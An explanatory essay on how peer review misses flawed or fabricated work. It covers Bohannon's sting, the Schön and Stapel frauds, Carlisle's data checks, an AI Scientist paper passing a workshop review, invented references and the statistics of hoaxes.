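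Cabanac and Labbé found that people had edited the bibliographies of some generated papers to include genuine references, which would raise the citation counts of the researchers they named. Labbé had already shown how well this could work. In 2010 he generated 102 papers under the name of a fictional scientist, Ike Antkare, and got Google Scholar to index them, which briefly made Antkare the 21st most cited scientist in the world.

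SCIgen papers are rare. Cabanac and Labbé estimate that they make up 75 in every million papers in computing and information science. But this counts only published papers, and nobody knows how many others referees and editors rejected. The preprint server arXiv, which screens submissions with software and doesn't use referees, seems to have let in only one. We don't know how many people tried to post one there, but software can clearly spot this kind of nonsense easily.

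Cabanac and his colleagues have found many more papers with what they call tortured phrases. Authors copy published text and replace words with synonyms to get past plagiarism checkers, so that "artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness". By October 2021 the researchers had flagged 1,823 such papers. One Elsevier journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, had published about 400 problematic papers and had been taking less and less time to assess submissions. A referee who worked in computing would surely have asked what "counterfeit consciousness" meant, so referees probably read few of these papers carefully.

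### What Bohannon planted

In a passage quoted in Language Log's *The open access hoax and other failures of peer review*, Bohannon explains that he wrote a template in which molecule X from lichen species Y slows the growth of cancer cell Z. A program filled in X, Y and Z differently for each journal and added invented authors from invented African institutions, such as the Wassee Institute of Medicine. The science was otherwise identical in every copy. Bohannon hoped that editors who found nothing about an African institution online would be less suspicious.

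According to Under the C Blog (2013), he thought the most obvious flaw was in the first graph. The caption claimed that the effect on the cells depended on the dose, and the rest of the paper relied on this claim. But the graph showed about the same effect at every dose, so a referee could have caught the error just by comparing the graph with its caption.

The experiments also lacked proper controls. The imaginary researchers had dissolved the molecule in a liquid containing a lot of alcohol, which harms cells, but gave the comparison cells no alcohol. In another experiment, they combined the molecule with radiation but did not irradiate the comparison cells. Alcohol and radiation could explain everything they saw. The paper also proposed using the molecule to treat people, although nobody had tested it in a clinical trial. Quartz's *A shocking number of academic journals have accepted studies*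 calls this a subtler flaw, but just as much of a warning sign to scientists.

### What the journals did

From January to August 2013, Bohannon sent about ten papers a week, one to each of 304 publishers. By the time *Science* printed his article that October, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Another 20 said they were still reviewing it, and 29 seemed to have closed down. Acceptances took 40 days on average, and rejections took 24.

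According to Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, only 106 journals showed any sign of having reviewed the paper, and 70% of those accepted it. Most of the reviews dealt only with layout, formatting and language. Only 36 of the 304 submissions led to comments that recognised any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those 36 anyway.

The *Journal of International Medical Research*, which belongs to the large publisher Sage, was one of the journals that accepted the paper. It asked for no changes to the science and sent an invoice for $3,100. Its editor-in-chief, Malcolm Lader, took full responsibility but said that the journal could still have rejected the paper during technical editing. He also complained that research requires some trust and that Bohannon had damaged it. But a reviewer could have seen that the graph contradicted its caption without doubting the author's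 honesty.

Some journals handled the paper well. *PLOS ONE*, a very large open-access journal, rejected it after the review Bohannon considered most rigorous. It was the only journal to raise the paper's ethical problems, such as the lack of information on how the researchers had treated their animals.

### Did 52% or 60% of journals accept the paper?

The 157 acceptances were 52% of all 304 submissions and 62% of the 255 that received a decision. The lower figure includes the 29 abandoned journals and the 20 undecided ones as if they had not been fooled. People often round the higher figure to 60%.

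The second figure is the better measure of how journals decide, but it covers only the decisions received before the story went to press. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Post Open Access Sting* (2013), an interview a month after publication, Bohannon said that another acceptance had arrived on press day, one had just come from a journal he had classified as dead, and a few more rejections had come in too.

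Of the 255 decisions, 149 (58%) came without any sign of peer review. This share is easy to confuse with the acceptance rate, which is also close to 60%.

### The missing comparison

Bohannon tested only open-access journals that charge authors a fee. He left out subscription journals because they take too long to review papers. *Open Access Sting Reveals Deception, Missed Opportunities* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2013) reports that critics quickly objected to the lack of a control group. They were right that, without one, his results could not show that open-access journals do worse than others.

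The fee may matter, because a journal that earns money only when it accepts a paper has an incentive to accept it. Language Log calls this way of funding journals an invitation to fraud. But fee-charging journals differed greatly. Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) explains that Bohannon took his targets from the Directory of Open Access Journals and from a list of possibly predatory publishers kept by the librarian Jeffrey Beall. Among publishers that reached a decision, 82% of those on Beall's list accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in the directory.

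Subscription publishers have published nonsense papers too, since all the SCIgen papers that Labbé reported in 2014 were in products that libraries paid for. Most of these were conference papers, so we can't infer from them what a good subscription journal would have done with Bohannon's manuscript. Language Log suggests that bad papers in journals like *Science* are usually of another kind, with exciting results and basic flaws in the concept or the experiment.

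### A language model's paper passes review

Computer-generated nonsense gradually became harder to recognise. Christoph Bartneck, a researcher in New Zealand, wrote an abstract for a nuclear physics conference by accepting his phone's suggestions for the next word. One sentence began "Nuclear energy is not a nuclear nuclear power", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Who's Iris Pear?*. The organisers accepted the abstract within three hours and offered him registration for $1,099.

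Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also produce text by predicting what comes next, but they use far more of the preceding text, so their sentences follow from each other and stay on the subject. They don't rely on a fixed stock of phrases, so Labbé's method of searching for SCIgen's vocabulary would not detect text they wrote. A referee can no longer reject a generated paper as gibberish and has to judge whether the research is any good.

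The best-documented test used The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. It proposes an idea, checks whether someone has already published it, writes and runs the experiment code, and writes the paper. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report submitting three of the system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The workshop was about ideas that had unexpectedly failed.

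One paper reported obstacles to a method for helping neural networks generalise. Its three referees gave it scores of 6 ("weak accept"), 7 ("accept") and 6, and the average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it because they had agreed beforehand to withdraw all three of their papers. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that the other two, one on mislabelled data and one on detecting pests, did not score well enough.

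The conference and the workshop organisers had given permission, and the referees knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, though not which ones, so this was not a hoax. Nobody edited the papers, but the team chose the most promising outputs at each stage, so the referees saw stronger papers than they would have otherwise. The team checked that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and did what it was supposed to, and that the formatting was correct.

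The workshop also had a low standard, accepting 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three typical papers each had a 70% chance, there would be a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, and the average would be about two. So The AI Scientist, with one acceptance, did slightly worse than an ordinary group of authors might have. The team's own reviewers thought that the successful paper was good enough for the workshop and that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. If they were right, the referees made no mistake in giving the successful paper a modest score.

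The system used models such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o, according to Scientific American, and AI companies have since released far stronger ones. Lu and colleagues found that an AI reviewer rated the papers steadily higher as they used newer models. Referees in late 2026 should expect generated papers that are much harder to fault than this one.

### Invented references

Language models have also left errors that anyone can check, because they sometimes cite papers that do not exist, with plausible titles and the names of real researchers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections. It found that references to non-existent papers rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 in 2025 alone.

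These references were spread across many papers, but they were more common in papers that showed signs of AI writing and in those by small teams or early-career researchers. Yin found that preprint moderators and journals each caught only a fraction of them.

In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of the more than 4,800 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, or about 1% of them. The company had a product to promote, but anyone can check whether a reference exists. Each of the affected papers had passed a review process that normally involves several referees.

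An invented reference shows that the authors had not read everything they cited, and that no referee had looked up that reference and objected, though it doesn't necessarily make the paper's results wrong. Few referees would look up every item in a list of fifty, because that would take hours and they expect the list to be honest. The fraudulent SCIgen papers, by contrast, had meaningless text, but many of their references were real.

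Invented references may be an easier problem to solve than most, because software can check a reference list quickly. At the end of November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Better models and automatic checks could help make that true of new papers, but they would not remove the invented references already in print, which later authors may copy.

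### Unread, overruled or missed

A bad paper can be accepted because nobody read it, because a referee saw the flaws and the editor accepted it anyway, or because a referee read it and missed the flaws. The table uses Bohannon's figures to give estimates of how often each happened in his test. The estimates assume that all 36 journals whose reviews mentioned a flaw had made a decision, and the approximate numbers were calculated from the rounded figure of 70%.

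| What the journal did | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Showed no sign of review | about 83 | about 66 |
| Sent a review that named no scientific flaw | about 58 | about 12 |
| Sent a review that named a scientific flaw | 16 | 20 |

Just over half of the acceptances came from journals where, as far as anyone can tell, no referee had read the paper. Certainly no referee read "Rooter", and almost certainly none read the paper from the Center for Research in Applied Phrenology or Bartneck's abstract. The SCIgen papers that Labbé found probably went unread too, despite Springer's assurance about peer review, though a few may have had a reviewer like Schlangemann's, who read the words without understanding them. We can't learn from these cases how well a careful expert finds errors.

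The rejections without review are more encouraging, because in most cases an editor had presumably looked at the paper and seen that it was not worth a referee's time. Journals that showed no sign of review accepted the paper 56% of the time, compared with 83% for journals that sent a review naming no scientific flaw. A superficial review may be worse than none if it reassures an editor who would otherwise have looked more closely.

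In 16 cases, editors overruled or ignored the referees' criticism and accepted the paper. Better referees would not have helped much, because the editors already had good reason to reject it. Bohannon's figures don't show why the editors did so, but their journals stood to collect a fee.

That leaves about 58 acceptances in which someone reviewed the paper but reported none of its scientific flaws. Conference papers with invented references also belong in this group, although a referee can read a paper attentively without checking its bibliography. The AI Scientist's paper belongs in none of the groups, because nobody has shown that it had a flaw that should have kept it out of the workshop.

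Even these 58 acceptances are poor evidence of how well careful experts catch errors. Only about a third of the journals that reviewed Bohannon's paper named any scientific problem with it, whereas 84% of individual referees in the *BMJ* trial by Godlee and colleagues reported at least one of the eight planted weaknesses. Bohannon's errors were meant to be obvious, and some journals would have had more than one referee, so his reviewers should have done better than the *BMJ*'s if they were trying equally hard. Most of Bohannon's reviewers commented on layout and language instead, which suggests that they never seriously examined the science.

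## How did Schön and Stapel get invented data past referees?

Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist, and Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist, published invented results in leading journals for years. Their referees probably read more carefully than most reviewers of Bohannon's cancer paper. After other researchers exposed them, one committee examined Schön's papers in detail for Bell Labs, the American laboratory that employed him, and three did the same with Stapel's for the Dutch universities where he had worked. We can work out from their findings which signs of invention were visible in the papers and which could be found only in the data or the laboratory.

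### Schön's breakthroughs

Schön reported making lasers, superconductors and transistors from carbon-based crystals and plastics, which normally conduct electricity badly. A superconductor carries current without resistance, and a transistor is the tiny switch that engineers use to build computer chips. In 2001 he announced a transistor whose working part was a single molecule. Chipmakers had been shrinking silicon transistors for decades and expected to reach a limit, which helps explain why *Nature* and *Science* wanted his papers. At his peak, he put his name to a new paper about every eight days.

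Managers at Bell Labs heard of problems with Schön's work in the autumn of 2001 but attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct*. The following spring, Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, noticed identical noise in Schön's graphs of two experiments at very different temperatures. Paul McEuen of Cornell then found the same noise in a third paper. Salon (2002) reports that Schön called the duplicated figures a clerical error and offered substitutes. Bell Labs appointed a committee of five, led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford.

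### Why identical noise is strong evidence

Every measurement of an electric current contains small random ups and downs, called noise. Two devices of the same design should produce curves of much the same shape, but the noise should differ, even between two measurements of the same device.

Suppose a graph has 50 points, each above or below a smooth trend. If the noise at each point is independent of the rest, a second experiment has a one in two chance of landing on the same side as the first at any given point. The chance of this happening at all 50 points is one in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a thousand trillion. Identical noise is even less likely, because the size of each fluctuation would have to match too.

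Interference from a nearby machine can put a similar ripple into two measurements, but it is very unlikely to produce identical curves from different devices at different temperatures. If two such graphs have identical noise, they almost certainly show the same data, with at least one of them mislabeled. The match doesn't prove that anyone invented the data, since an author in a hurry might attach the wrong file.

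### What the Beasley committee found

In *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) examined 24 allegations against Schön, chosen from complaints about 25 papers with 20 co-authors. The allegations were that he had used the same data for different materials or devices, that his data were more precise than a real experiment could produce, or that his results contradicted known physics.

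The committee questioned all the co-authors and interviewed Schön and his three main collaborators. It could not check the original measurements. Schön had deleted almost all of them, reportedly because his old computer was short of memory, and no working devices survived. But the committee had electronic drafts of many of the papers, which still contained the processed numbers behind the graphs, so it could compare curves exactly instead of judging by eye.

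The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases. Schön said that using a whole data set twice could have been an honest mistake, and the committee replied that he made such mistakes too often. That excuse is much weaker for the graphs into which he had copied single curves, or parts of curves, from other experiments, because attaching the wrong file would not put part of a curve into another graph. He had also plotted mathematical functions as if they were measurements. Schön admitted many of these substitutions, but said he had only wanted to show more convincingly what he had really observed. He could not explain a figure on superconductivity in polythiophene, a plastic, in which identical curves appeared several times. The committee concluded that these curves could not be real data.

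The committee (Beasley and colleagues) cleared all the co-authors of misconduct. Other people had supplied materials, but with minor exceptions Schön had built the devices, measured them and processed the data alone, and no colleague had witnessed any of the most important results. The committee thought that co-authors implicitly vouch for a paper, but it found no accepted standard for how much they should check. It concluded that they had mostly met their responsibilities, but left the question open for one of them. Its summary did not discuss the journals' referees, who had seen even less of the work than the co-authors.

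### What Schön's referees could have seen

The polythiophene figure is the clearest warning sign within a single manuscript. A referee could in principle have noticed its repeated curves, although the committee had the numbers and a referee had only the drawing. Most of the other duplication was spread over several papers. Wolfgang Stroebe, in *The Levelt critique of social psychology is “sloppy science”*, points out that *Science* published two articles by Schön with nearly identical graphs, supposedly of different devices. The first article's referees had no earlier graph to compare, and the second's would have had to remember the first graph or look it up.

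Referees who knew the field could also have questioned results that contradicted known physics or looked too precise. But a referee who expects a breakthrough may take a surprising result for a discovery, and journals were interested in Schön's papers because the results were surprising.

Referees might have learned more by asking Schön two questions than by reading more closely. They could have asked who else had seen the device work, and an honest answer would have been nobody. They could also have asked for the original measurements, which Schön might have had to admit he no longer had.

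### How Stapel supplied his data

Stapel worked in Amsterdam, Groningen and finally Tilburg, where he became dean of the social science faculty. *Falende wetenschap* ("Failing science", 2012), by the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees, reconstructs his usual method. He and a student or colleague would work out a theory and design an experiment to test it. His partner would prepare the questionnaires and often, at his request, a table of expected results. Stapel then said he would run the experiment at schools where he had contacts, with assistants his partner never met.

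Stapel never ran these experiments. He threw the questionnaires away and filled in a data file himself. A few weeks later he gave his research partner the file, or even finished tables, to write up. Sometimes he altered real answers that student assistants had typed in, then passed them on to the doctoral student whose project it was. At other times he told a colleague that he happened to have an old, unused data set that suited the colleague's question perfectly.

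The people who analysed the data and helped write the papers therefore usually believed in them. The committees found no sign that any co-author had knowingly taken part in the fraud, but thought some should have been more critical.

### How junior researchers exposed him

In late August 2011, three junior researchers at Tilburg told the head of their department that they suspected Stapel of falsifying data. They had watched him for months and collected enough details to make a case. The university suspended him in early September and dismissed him soon afterwards.

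Three other junior researchers had already raised concerns about Stapel's data sets, and two professors had noticed data that looked too good to be true, but nobody had followed up. Stapel was powerful and well liked, and he taught his department's course on research ethics. When a master's student found suspicious patterns in some data, Stapel told her that if she wanted a job there, she had to show she could finish things and just write up the results.

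The committees examined all 137 of Stapel's publications. They established fraud in 55 and found substantial evidence of it in another 10. (*Data-NoMAD* gives a figure of up to 58, which is between 55 and the combined total of 65.) Ten dissertations he had supervised also relied partly on invented data. According to Levelt and the other two committee chairs, 70 co-authors and many referees had handled the publications.

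### Signs of invention in print

For 49 of the 137 publications, including all 32 from Stapel's Amsterdam years, the investigators had no data or research materials. Their statisticians had to work from the printed text, much as a referee does, and they found substantial evidence of fraud in 10 of the 49 (20%). For the other 88, the investigators usually had data files, research materials or Stapel's admissions, and they established fraud in 55 (63%).

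The two groups are not fully comparable. Most of the 49 were early papers, and Stapel said his methods had been "grey" in Amsterdam and turned "black" only in Groningen. Through his lawyer, he said he could not remember any fraud in Amsterdam. The statisticians also knew whose work they were reading. Still, their work shows that a trained reader with enough time could find strong signs of invention in some of his papers without seeing any data.

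A reader with introductory statistics could have spotted some of these signs. One article reported a series of results such as "t = 0.90, p < .05". The t-value compares the difference between two groups with the variation that chance would produce, and it normally has to be about 2 or more before p falls below .05. A t of 0.90 gives a p-value of nearly .4. A co-author was surprised when the Levelt committee called this nonsense.

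Repeated numbers were another sign. In a 2008 paper about facial expressions in *Psychological Science*, 15 of the 32 cells in one table repeated the same means and standard deviations. In another article, the average scores from supposedly independent experiments agreed to four decimal places. Two groups of real people almost never give exactly the same average and spread, so these matches are suspicious for the same reason as Schön's noise.

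Stapel's effects were also far too large. The committees had students check a sample of articles from two journals in which he often published, and the experiments in those articles explained an average of 22% of the variation in people's scores. Some of Stapel's explained 85% or even 95%, so you could predict someone's score almost exactly from the group they were in.

A few signs could be spotted only by calculation. One article reported 24 tests for a difference between two groups, all with a test statistic, F, below 1, which let Stapel report no difference. When there is no real difference, F falls below 1 about 68% of the time. If the tests were independent, all 24 would do so only about once in 10,000 attempts. In other cases, the mean and standard deviation implied that everyone had chosen either the lowest or the highest answer on the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, for instance, a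 mean of 4 with a standard deviation of 3 is practically possible only if half the people answered 1 and the other half 7.

### Journals that asked for tidier results

The committees blamed editors and referees for some of their requests to authors, as well as for overlooking these signs. Co-authors told the committees that editors and referees had quite often asked authors to leave out variables that did not fit the story. Some referees had suggested not mentioning experimental conditions in which an expected effect failed to appear. Others had asked for pilot studies, which the authors ran afterwards and reported as if they had come first.

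Co-authors had an interest in sharing the blame, and their accounts do not show how common such requests were. But Stapel, who had the same interest, described something similar to the journalist Yudhijit Bhattacharjee in a 2013 interview quoted in *Fraud & misconduct*. He said his early papers had reported complicated relationships, and that editors told him to "make it simpler".

If the accounts are accurate, they help explain why nobody found Stapel's results too neat. Referees who often see honest papers with the awkward results left out get used to tidy findings, so an invented paper looks normal to them. Times Higher Education quotes the committees' interim report, which said that Stapel's "verification factory" should have aroused great mistrust among journals, but journals that preferred confirmed hypotheses were unlikely to be suspicious.

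### Is it a referee's job to detect fraud?

Many scientists would say that referees are not there to catch fraud. Stroebe, a social psychologist like Stapel, argues that referees miss it partly because it is very rare, so they don't think of it. They also see only one paper at a time, and the effects that fraudsters report are usually plausible. He accuses the committees that investigated Stapel of hindsight bias, the tendency to find things obvious once you know how they turned out. The committees knew that much of the work was false, while the referees were judging papers by a prominent researcher with a spotless reputation.

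Stroebe and two colleagues studied 40 major fraud cases and found that hardly any were discovered during peer review. This result may understate how often referees catch fraud, because fraud stopped before publication seldom becomes a known case.

The defence is convincing for Stapel's invented school experiments, since nothing in a well-written method section shows that nobody visited the schools. It is less convincing for the impossible p-values, which are errors whether or not anyone lied. Checking whether the numbers support the claims is part of ordinary refereeing. One of Stroebe's own examples also weakens the defence. John Darsee, a medical researcher who invented data, published a family tree in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which a 17-year-old father had an eight-year-old child. The father would have been nine when the child was born, and a referee could question that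 while still assuming that Darsee was honest.

The table sorts some of the anomalies by what a reader needed in order to find them.

| Anomaly | Whose work | What a reader needed |
|---|---|---|
| Identical curves within one figure | Schön | The manuscript |
| Impossible p-values | Stapel | The manuscript |
| The same means and standard deviations in 15 of 32 cells | Stapel | The manuscript |
| Nearly identical graphs for different devices | Schön | Two papers |
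| Eight cells that match a table in another article | Stapel | Two papers |
| Answers copied from one experiment to another | Stapel | The data files, usually sorted in a new order |
| Experiments that never took place | Stapel | The completed questionnaires, or a call to the school |

The defence fails for the first three rows and holds for the last two. Whether a referee should look up an author's earlier papers is a matter of opinion, but software could do much of that work. In their published reply to critics, the three chairs similarly found it remarkable that so many referees had missed "manifest, often tendentious sloppiness", and accepted that a comparison with other sciences would probably have shown social psychology was not unique.

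Referees should have reported these errors, but we can't count on them to do so. Most of the people who searched a contradictory trial report for discrepancies found none, and readers in Augusteijn and colleagues' experiment rated an abstract no lower when its p-value was wrong. Even a complaint might not have stopped Stapel. At least once, after a journal had commented on a paper, he took back the data set for "further analysis" and returned it with about ten new observations, which neatly confirmed all the hypotheses. The dog-park hoaxers had answered their referees in much the same way, with more invented detail.

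### What Carlisle found with and without the data

Carlisle's study of trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* is the best guide to how much more a reader can find with the underlying data. He judged that 44% of trials with patient-level spreadsheets contained false data, compared with 2% of those without. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought the false data bad enough to destroy its scientific value, and zombies made up 26% of the trials with a spreadsheet and 1% of those without.

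His early habit of requesting spreadsheets only for suspicious trials does not seem to explain most of the difference. Before the journal began requesting spreadsheets routinely, he obtained 16 and found false data in eight. Afterwards he obtained 137, most of them through routine requests, and found false data in 59, or 43%. The two shares are rough, because 16 is a small number and the routine requests went to countries that submitted many papers, but the share hardly fell once suspicion was no longer the main reason for asking.

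Carlisle also counted impossible values and incorrect calculations as "false", so the label does not always mean fraud. The journal published two of the trials after their authors had corrected what he took to be honest mistakes. The judgements were his own opinion, which he calls the most important problem with his paper.

The manuscripts contained much less evidence than the spreadsheets. A typical trial report gives averages for about five characteristics of the patients at the start, such as age and height, while the typical spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle had developed a statistical test that uses these averages to check whether the groups are more alike, or less alike, than random allocation would normally make them. Of the 73 trials in which he found false data, 61 (84%) would have passed this test at the threshold he mentions for starting an investigation, so even a reader with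 his skill and method would have missed them from those averages alone.

He did identify three zombie trials without a spreadsheet of patient data. One reported 32 percentages or rates, and each corresponded to an even number of patients. In another, 21 of the 23 p-values were wrong, and the third contained graphs copied from a published paper. A referee who read slowly and did some arithmetic could have found these signs, as well as the repetitions in Stapel's tables.

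Carlisle's most telling example is a trial that he read first without its spreadsheet of data and then with it. He edited the paper through five revisions without suspecting anything, and the journal published it in March 2019. That month the journal began routinely requesting data and asked for the trial's spreadsheet, which had 536 rows and 91 columns. When Carlisle sorted the rows by age, height and weight, he found blocks of copied data. Differences between readers or trials can't explain why he found the fault only the second time, although he was also looking harder then.

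Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, reached a similar conclusion from later submissions to the same journal. The problematic trials each came from a single hospital or centre and tended to have fewer authors, but he could not otherwise reliably tell them apart from the others. Identifying them often depended on the patients' data.

### Having the data is not enough

Many of Stapel's co-authors had the invented data on their own computers and analysed it closely, but for years they noticed nothing, or nothing they dared to pursue. The copying in these files usually became visible only when someone sorted the rows by people's answers instead of by participant number, which a co-author who trusts the data has no reason to do. This suggests that Uri Simonsohn, who has exposed other cases of invented data in psychology, was too optimistic when he told *Nature*, in an interview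 quoted by The Psychologist, that fabrication can hardly go undetected "if people can look at your data".

Checking spreadsheets also takes time. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on the spreadsheet of the trial he had edited, while referees in the *BMJ* training trial spent just under two hours on a whole paper. He found the false data in some files only when he looked a second time. He had to go through the files of three trials by the same authors together before he noticed that some patients appeared more than once, with changed ages, heights or weights. He thinks journals could employ a part-time analyst and automate some of the checks. A journal that sends spreadsheets to ordinary referees and asks for nothing else would probably gain much less than his figures suggest.

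Rejection by one well-equipped journal may not stop a paper from being published. Carlisle found that 24 of the trials with false data later appeared in journals, including 15 he had called zombies. *Anaesthesia* published three of the 24. The editors of the other journals may never have seen the spreadsheets, and confidentiality rules made it hard for Carlisle to warn them.

Stapel typed in his numbers by hand, and people are bad at imitating chance. The Dutch committees expected future forgers to use the simulation tools in standard statistical software, which can produce data with realistic noise. A referee might find nothing wrong with such data, so the committees also recommended keeping the completed questionnaires and other original records. According to Scientific American, journals did not question papers in which Stapel left out where the data came from.

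The committees also recommended repeating experiments, which tests a result without relying on the author's files. A few researchers had tried this with Stapel's work and failed to get his results. They assumed they lacked his skill, and journals did not want to publish failed replications, so the referees of his later papers never heard about them.

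## What can a successful hoax tell us about how reliable reviewers are?

One accepted hoax shows that reviewers can pass bad work, but it doesn't show how often they do. Like the failed attempts to repeat Stapel's experiments, failed hoaxes seldom get published, so people hear mainly about the bad papers that got through and may conclude too readily that reviewers often pass bad work.

To measure how often reviewers accept bad papers, a researcher has to set the number of submissions in advance, because anyone who keeps submitting until a paper is accepted will probably succeed eventually. The researcher also has to report every outcome, including rejections. Some of the submissions have to be sound papers, because a journal that accepts a third of bad papers may be careless about errors, or may accept a third of all papers regardless of quality.

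Sokal made one attempt, which is too few to estimate an acceptance rate. Bohannon had a fixed list of 304 publishers and reported what each did, but he sent no sound papers for comparison. Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian reported the fate of all 20 of their papers, which is more than most hoaxers do. However, they stopped because of press attention rather than at a planned point, and they concede in their Areo essay that the study was not "particularly controlled".

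### How repeated attempts produce a success

Suppose that any journal has a 10% chance of accepting a certain bad paper, and that each journal decides independently. The chance that seven journals all reject it is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so the chance that at least one accepts it is about 52%. A hoaxer who tries seven journals will probably succeed, even though each journal has a 90% chance of correctly rejecting the paper.

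| Chance that one journal accepts | At least one success in 7 tries | At least one success in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 64% |
| 10% | 52% | 88% |
| 30% | 92% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |

A hoaxer who submits 20 papers will very probably get at least one accepted, whether journals accept 10% of such papers or 50%. We therefore learn little about the acceptance rate from hearing that a hoax succeeded. We would learn much more from the number of rejections, since we would expect about 18 at a 10% acceptance rate and 10 at a 50% rate.

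If 20 people each try one hoax with a 10% chance of success, about two of them will get a paper accepted and have a story to publish. The other 18 will have found evidence against their own point. Nobody knows how many hoaxes have failed, so it's impossible to work out a success rate from the famous ones.

Accounts of a hoax can leave out a rejection even when it is known. People used Lindsay and Boghossian's 2017 paper about penises and climate change in arguments about the standards of gender studies, although a journal in that field had rejected it. Lagerspetz points out that the journal that published it had no direct connection with gender studies.

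Hoaxers also choose their targets. The MIT students picked a conference that was already notorious, and Sokal picked a journal whose politics he could flatter. This makes sense if the aim is to show that review can fail, but any success rate then applies only to targets that looked easy. Lagerspetz found it unclear how the grievance-studies authors had chosen their journals.

Sokal (1997), in *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove*, argued that the real quotations in his article mattered more than its publication. This avoids the objection that he fooled only one marginal journal, but it introduces another selection effect, because he picked the silliest quotations he could find. The quotations are good evidence that well-known authors wrote those sentences, but they don't reliably show how much of the field's work is like that.

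### Seven acceptances out of how many?

The grievance-studies authors got seven acceptances, but their success rate depends on what we divide the seven by.

| What we count | Accepted | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 7 of 20 | 35% | 18% to 57% |
| Papers that journals accepted or the authors gave up on | 7 of 13 | 54% | 29% to 77% |
| Final decisions by editors | 7 of 21 | 33% | 17% to 55% |
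| All submissions, by Lindsay's later count | 7 of 48 | 15% | 7% to 27% |

Dividing by all 20 papers treats the seven undecided ones as failures, although journals might have accepted some of them. If they had accepted all seven, the share would have been 70%. Leaving out the undecided papers gives 54%, but this tends to favour the hoaxers, because a paper counts as a success after one acceptance but as a failure only once its authors give up on it. Two of the seven undecided papers had just been rejected, and the authors had run out of time to send them elsewhere.

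Lagerspetz went through the correspondence and counted 19 manuscripts, 28 submissions and 21 final decisions by editors. The count of decisions is the best guide to what happens when one journal considers one of these papers. A rate per paper also depends on how many journals the authors are willing to try. If each journal has a one in three chance of accepting a paper and the authors are willing to try three, the chance that one accepts it is 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%, even though no journal has become more lenient.

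Lindsay later wrote on Twitter that they had made 48 submissions. Lagerspetz thinks this total includes early attempts that the authors' website does not report. If so, the published record leaves out some failures even in this unusually open case. The 15% figure slightly understates the acceptance rate because some of those submissions never received a final decision.

To judge referees, we need the acceptance rate for the papers they reviewed, but these figures include papers that editors rejected without consulting referees. Lagerspetz counted 11 manuscripts that went to referees. Journals accepted six of them, or 55%. The seventh accepted paper, the poetry, wasn't reviewed. According to the hoaxers' essay, 80% of the 20 papers, or 16, went to full review, which would make the rate six out of 16, or 38%.

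The confidence intervals in the table use Wilson's method, a standard choice for small samples. For seven papers accepted out of 20, the interval is 18% to 57%, which means roughly that any true acceptance rate in that range could plausibly have produced the result. Even this wide range is too narrow, because the method assumes that the papers were independent and equally likely to be accepted.

The chance of success was close to zero for the crude early papers and much higher once the authors had learned from their referees, so there is no single rate to estimate. The outcomes were also linked, because the same three people wrote all the papers, three of which were versions of *Mein Kampf*, and sent two to the same philosophy journal, *Hypatia*. Editors who liked the style of one paper would probably like the style of the next.

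Linked outcomes carry less information than independent ones. If the outcomes of any two of n papers have a correlation of r, the n papers provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent papers. If r is only 0.1, the 20 papers are equivalent to 20 / 2.9, or about seven, and the interval widens to between 11% and 69%. The true correlation is unknown. Adjustments of this kind also cannot correct for the choice of journals, because a confidence interval allows only for chance.

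People also disagree about whether all seven acceptances were mistakes. In *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, Cole looks at the restaurant paper, which the hoaxers described as an attempt to make men's ordinary attraction to women look like a problem. The invented customers make violent sexual remarks about the waitresses, and one asks a waitress to hold his penis. A referee could reasonably think this behaviour was a problem. The data were false, but the referee had no way of knowing that, so it is hard to say what the referee should have caught.

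### How many accepted papers are flawed?

The number of bad papers in a journal depends partly on the base rate, which here is the share of submissions that are fatally flawed. A reader therefore can't work out that number from the success rate of hoaxes alone, even if the success rate is exact.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions, of which 20 are fatally flawed, and accepts 10% of the flawed papers and 25% of the rest. These figures are invented to illustrate the calculation.

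| | Fatally flawed | Other papers | Share that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 20 | 980 | 2.0% |
| Accepted | 2 | 245 | 0.8% |
| Rejected | 18 | 735 | 2.4% |

A hoaxer who tested this journal many times would succeed one time in ten, yet only two of the 247 papers it publishes are fatally flawed. That is mostly because 98% of the papers submitted had no fatal flaw. The referees reduced the share of flawed papers from 2% to 0.8%.

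Bayes' rule gives the same answer and separates what the authors did from what the referees did. In its odds form, it multiplies the odds that a paper is flawed before the decision by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much the decision should change our minds:

```
odds after acceptance = odds before × (acceptance rate for flawed papers ÷ acceptance rate for others)
                      = 20/980      × (0.10 ÷ 0.25)
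                      = 2/245
```

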